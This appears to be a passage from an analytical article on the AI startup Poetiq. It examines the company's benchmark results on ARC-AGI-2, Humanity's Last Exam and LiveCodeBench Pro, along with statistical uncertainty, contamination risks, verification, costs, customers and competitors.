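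The gain in points also tends to shrink as models improve, because fewer failures are left to fix. Poetiq's solver removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's failures. If it did the same for a model that solves 90.4% of the puzzles, it would add about three points. At the same extra cost of $29.76 a puzzle, each additional solution would cost about $930, compared with $129 in the verified run. A cheaper harness, or one that removes a larger share of failures, would lower the cost per additional solution. Imbue's harness was cheaper and removed a larger share.

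A customer's problems may be much harder for the new models than ARC-AGI-2 is. If the newest model solves half of them, a harness that removes a third of the failures would add about 17 percentage points, and each extra solution would cost about $180.

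## Has the method worked on other tests and for customers?

Poetiq has reported high scores on two benchmarks that don't use coloured grids. In February 2026 it announced 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. In May it reported 93.9% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming-contest problems, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 High as the base model. Neither score appears to have had an outside check like ARC Prize's. Public sources up to early December 2026 show no named customer, revenue figure or further funding.

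### 55% on Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) with many contributing experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, their 2026 paper in Nature, explains that they made it because LLMs were already scoring above 90% on popular older tests. HLE has 2,500 questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities, and some include images. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives two examples. One asks for the maternal great-grandfather of Jason in Greek mythology, and the other asks how the forces relate to one another when a block attached to a rigid rod slides along a rail.

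Fischer told Lightcone that the previous best was 53.1%, which Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6 a week earlier. Poetiq led by 1.9 percentage points, or about 48 questions. The standard error of a score near 55% on 2,500 questions is about one point, so the lead is roughly 1.4 times the standard error of the difference between two independent scores. Poetiq's lead over Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2 was about as uncertain. A question-by-question comparison could make either lead look less uncertain.

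Systems that combine several models had already done well on the exam. Sup AI (2025) announced 52.15% in December with software that coordinates several models, and said that it had run the test itself. The video-call company Zoom reported 53.0% later that month. Zoom also maintains a list of results, Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, which collects scores that developers have published. These are some of its entries for the full set of questions:

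| System | Date | Score | Does the developer mention filtering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom Federated AI | 29 December 2025 | 53.0% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 53.1% | Yes |
| Poetiq | 10 February 2026 | 55.0% | None found |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 58.7% | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 64.7% | Yes |

Poetiq led this list for 23 days. By 23 July, eight systems had passed it.

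The last column matters because all the systems on the list could use tools such as web search. Copies of the exam and papers discussing it are online, so a system may find an answer instead of working it out. Filtering means blocking such pages. Zoom warns that a developer who doesn't mention filtering may have done it anyway, and that one who did filter may have missed some pages. Still, the developers of all eight systems above Poetiq mention filtering.

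A small leak of test answers could explain Poetiq's lead. If its system were only as good as Claude Opus 4.6, it would have missed 46.9% of the questions without help. Finding leaked answers to one in 25 of those would have raised its score by 1.9 points. There is no evidence that this happened, but the lead is too small to rule it out.

### What the 55% leaves open

Fischer did not name the base models in the interview, so it is hard to tell how much the harness added. Two strong models available at the time were Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 45.8% with tools, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 50.0%. The harness added 9.2 points and removed 17% of the model's failures if Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro, or added five points and removed 10% if it built on GPT-5.2 Pro. Either effect would be smaller than on ARC-AGI-2, where the solver removed a third of Gemini 3 Pro's failures.

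Fischer also did not say what data the meta-system had worked on. Zoom lists the score under the full set of 2,500 questions, so any that Poetiq used for development would also have counted towards the result. The effect might be modest. If the meta-system had used 300 of the questions, and the harness scored ten points higher on those than on unfamiliar ones, the overall score would be 1.2 points too high, though that is still most of the lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

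Fischer said that optimising the system for the exam cost less than $100,000, and that Poetiq had not published the cost of running the system. One of the hosts compared the $100,000 figure with the hundreds of millions of dollars that large companies spend to train a model, but Poetiq did not have to train the models it calls.

The running cost matters more to a customer. The verified ARC-AGI-2 run cost $30.57 a question, and at that rate all 2,500 questions on this exam would cost about $76,000. Without the actual cost, nobody can tell whether Poetiq's system was on the Pareto frontier for this exam or just spent more than its rivals.

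### Why a task with an automatic check is easier to improve

Fischer says the ARC result shows that Poetiq can improve a model's reasoning, and the HLE result shows "deep knowledge extraction", or getting more out of what a model has already learned. The two tasks also give a harness very different feedback.

Every HLE question has a known answer, which makes grading easy, but only the grader has it. While the harness is working on the Jason question, it has nothing like ARC's solved examples to test a guess against. It can search the web, but ancient writers disagree about who Jason's mother was, so a search may turn up support for more than one great-grandfather. The physics question is a little easier to check, because a model could simulate the motion in a program and compare the resulting forces with its formula. But if the model gets the set-up wrong, the simulation will contain the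 same mistake.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 30% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 40%. With a perfect check, eight independent attempts would find the right answer with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

Without a way to check answers, the harness can take a vote among its attempts, but a popular wrong answer will usually win. Extra attempts make this more likely and cost the customer more.

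An LLM that judges the answers falls somewhere in between. If it accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.3 × 0.9 ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.44

That is better than 30%, but nowhere near 94%.

Programming contests are at the other extreme. A typical problem comes with one or two sample inputs and their correct outputs, and a harness can often generate more checks itself. Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list, using at least one number. A program that tries every stretch of the list is easy to get right but far too slow for the contest, since a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion stretches. A faster program goes through the list once, keeping a running total and restarting from zero whenever the total becomes negative.

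The harness can run both programs on many short random lists and compare the outputs:

| List | Slow program | Fast program |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −5, 4, −1, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| −3, −1, −2 | −1 | 0 |

The fast program passes if the first list is the sample in the problem statement. The second list reveals that the program returns zero, the sum of no numbers, when every number is negative. The harness can send this case back to the model for repair. It can't do the same with ARC puzzles, because nobody can produce a fourth solved example without already knowing the rule.

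### The LiveCodeBench Pro result

In LiveCodeBench Pro, a model writes programs to solve contest problems. Each program must give the right output on hidden test inputs within time and memory limits. Poetiq used the problems labelled 25Q2, for the second quarter of 2025.

The Daily Pac (2026) reports that the meta-system built the harness automatically, without fine-tuning any model or accessing its internals. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained the most, rising from 50.0% to 79.9%. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super 120B improved by 12.8%, though it is unclear whether that means percentage points. The harness reached 93.9% with GPT-5.5 High. Poetiq also said that, as on ARC-AGI, its optimisation let a smaller, cheaper model outperform a larger one.

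The harness removed about 60% of Kimi K2.6's failures, compared with a third of Gemini 3 Pro's on ARC-AGI-2. This fits the idea that a refinement loop works best when programs can be tested thoroughly, but the models and problems are too different for a strict comparison.

The most useful part of the result is that the harness helped models from three unrelated companies. A harness that relied on one model's quirks probably would not have done that, which supports Fischer's claim that a customer can keep a harness and change the model inside it. Kimi K2.6 gained the most, from a starting score of only 50%, which is encouraging for companies that want to run an open-weight model themselves.

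Poetiq took the models' ordinary scores from the benchmark's leaderboard where it could. It tested the missing models itself, after checking that its setup reproduced the official scores of listed models. These checks make it unlikely that the gains come from easier grading, but they don't test whether the harness would do equally well on new problems.

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 both came out in April 2026, more than nine months after the quarter ended, so their training data may have included the problems and published solutions. As on ARC, that could inflate both the scores and the harness's gain. The scores could also be inflated if the meta-system tuned the harness to the same problems Poetiq then tested it on.

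Because the benchmark labels its problems by quarter, Poetiq could let the meta-system work only on problems from one quarter, freeze the harness, and test it on contests held after the base model's release. A gain of close to 30 points for Kimi K2.6 on that test would be much stronger evidence than the same gain on 25Q2.

### From contest problems to office work

Most of the work that companies want to automate is more like HLE than a programming contest, and some of it is harder to check than either. Salesforce, which sells business software and its own AI agents, contrasts tasks that have a verifiable output with a complex procurement decision, a contract negotiation or a payroll run, which involve several departments with competing goals. An agent that does its own part well can still create more work for everyone else.

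Salesforce sells the software that coordinates those departments, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise this, but the point is relevant to Poetiq's offer. A meta-system could learn from a few hundred past contracts which clauses a company's lawyers usually reject, but not whether a new contract is a good deal. That depends on facts that may not be in any of the documents and on results that arrive years later.

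Parts of such work can still be checked reliably. A program can test whether the figures in a payroll run add up and whether every employee appears once, even though it cannot determine who deserves a bonus. Poetiq's best early customers would therefore probably be companies with many narrow tasks in which mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply.

### Customers

No general product release has appeared in public sources since Fischer called for early-access sign-ups in February. The Lightcone hosts said they were looking forward to using the software at Y Combinator, but Y Combinator is an investor in Poetiq, and the hosts were expressing interest, not reporting a sale.

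The insurer AIG and the finance company SoFi are customers of Poetic, a different company, though they sometimes appear in searches for Poetiq's customers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI backs Poetic to automate underwriting and compliance*, names both and puts Poetic's valuation at $500 million.

Poetiq has named no customers, but this is weak evidence that it has none, because large companies often forbid suppliers to mention them. With $45.8 million and a handful of employees, the startup also does not need revenue quickly. Without named customers, all the public evidence for the method comes from benchmarks, where somebody else has already collected the problems and written the correct answers, which may be much of the work for a real customer.

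### Would the savings last long enough?

Poetiq's commercial case is that customers can avoid retraining models. According to Brannan, its agents take hours or days to deploy, compared with weeks for reinforcement learning. But building a harness also costs money, which the customer has to recoup before a new model makes the harness less useful.

Suppose a harness costs $100,000 to build, the upper limit that Fischer gave for HLE. It solves an extra 10% of a company's tasks, each solution is worth $50, and running it adds $2 to the cost of every task. The company gains

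0.10 × $50 − $2 = $3

per task, so it needs about 33,000 tasks to recover the $100,000. Now suppose a better base model arrives and the harness adds only five percentage points to it. The gain per task falls to $0.50, and recovering the same amount would take 200,000 tasks. A bank might process that many in a month, but a small law firm never would.

These figures are invented, but they show why it isn't quite enough for an old harness to work with a new model, as Fischer claims it does. The harness also has to keep adding more value than it costs to run. Poetiq could lower the running cost by using a cheaper base model, as the Kimi K2.6 result suggests, or the building cost by reusing what its meta-system learned on earlier problems.

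### Rivals and suppliers

Companies seem to value independence from any one model maker. Amazon (2026) sells a ready-made harness that works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and many others. A customer can have Claude plan a task, GPT-5.5 write the code and Gemini summarise the result in one session. Amazon says this ability to switch mattered most to its customers.

This helps Poetiq's sales pitch but weakens its claim to be different. A model maker has little reason to send a customer's easy questions to a competitor's cheaper model, but Amazon doesn't have this problem because it sells access to many companies' models. However, Amazon's harness is mainly for running agents, while Poetiq promises to find the design that makes an agent more accurate.

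Model makers are also moving towards that. OpenAI offers companies a platform called Frontier, with built-in tools for evaluating and optimising agents. Its agents also turn past work into memories they can use later. OpenAI can include such features with the models it already sells, while Poetiq has to persuade customers to sign a separate contract.

Model makers also benefit from Poetiq's success, which may make them less eager to compete with it. Gemini 3 Pro cost 38 times as much in the verified ARC-AGI-2 run as it did when used alone, and all of that money would normally go to Google. Fischer described the leading models as the foundation Poetiq builds on, not as its competitors.

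Noeri is probably the startup most similar to Poetiq. It announced $110 million in funding in November 2026, about 2.4 times Poetiq's seed round. According to Noeri's *The plural of intelligence*, the startup improves agents that a company already runs and also builds new ones. Its software changes an agent's tools and overall organisation, not just the prompts, and learns from the agent's everyday work with little labelled data. If that works, a customer would not have to collect the few hundred examples that Poetiq asks for.

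Poetiq's secrecy about its meta-system gives it some protection from competitors, but similar methods are public. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, for example, describes a search in which coding agents edit their own code. Such searches usually build on the agents with the best test scores, but those agents don't necessarily produce better successors, so the paper's method judges an agent by how well its descendants perform. A competitor could use the same idea to decide which harnesses to develop further.

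Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) reports that another company, Weco AI, had a system rewrite its own research agent for eight days, and that the result beat a harness experts had tuned by hand for two years. This makes Poetiq's account of its own meta-system more believable, but it also makes it less likely that Poetiq is the only company with one.

Copying a finished harness is even easier. Poetiq published its ARC solver, and both Imbue and Qiu and colleagues borrowed from it within months. A client who receives a harness as readable code and prompts could keep using it without paying for further work. Poetiq could prevent this by running the harness on its own computers, but some clients would then hesitate to send it confidential data.

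A company choosing between these suppliers could run its own test instead of relying on anyone's benchmark scores. It could collect 600 solved examples of its own problem, give each supplier the same 300, and test the finished agents on the other 300. If one agent solved 60% of those and another 50%, the gap would be about two and a half times its standard error, which is usually enough to choose between them. The company would also learn the cost per task.
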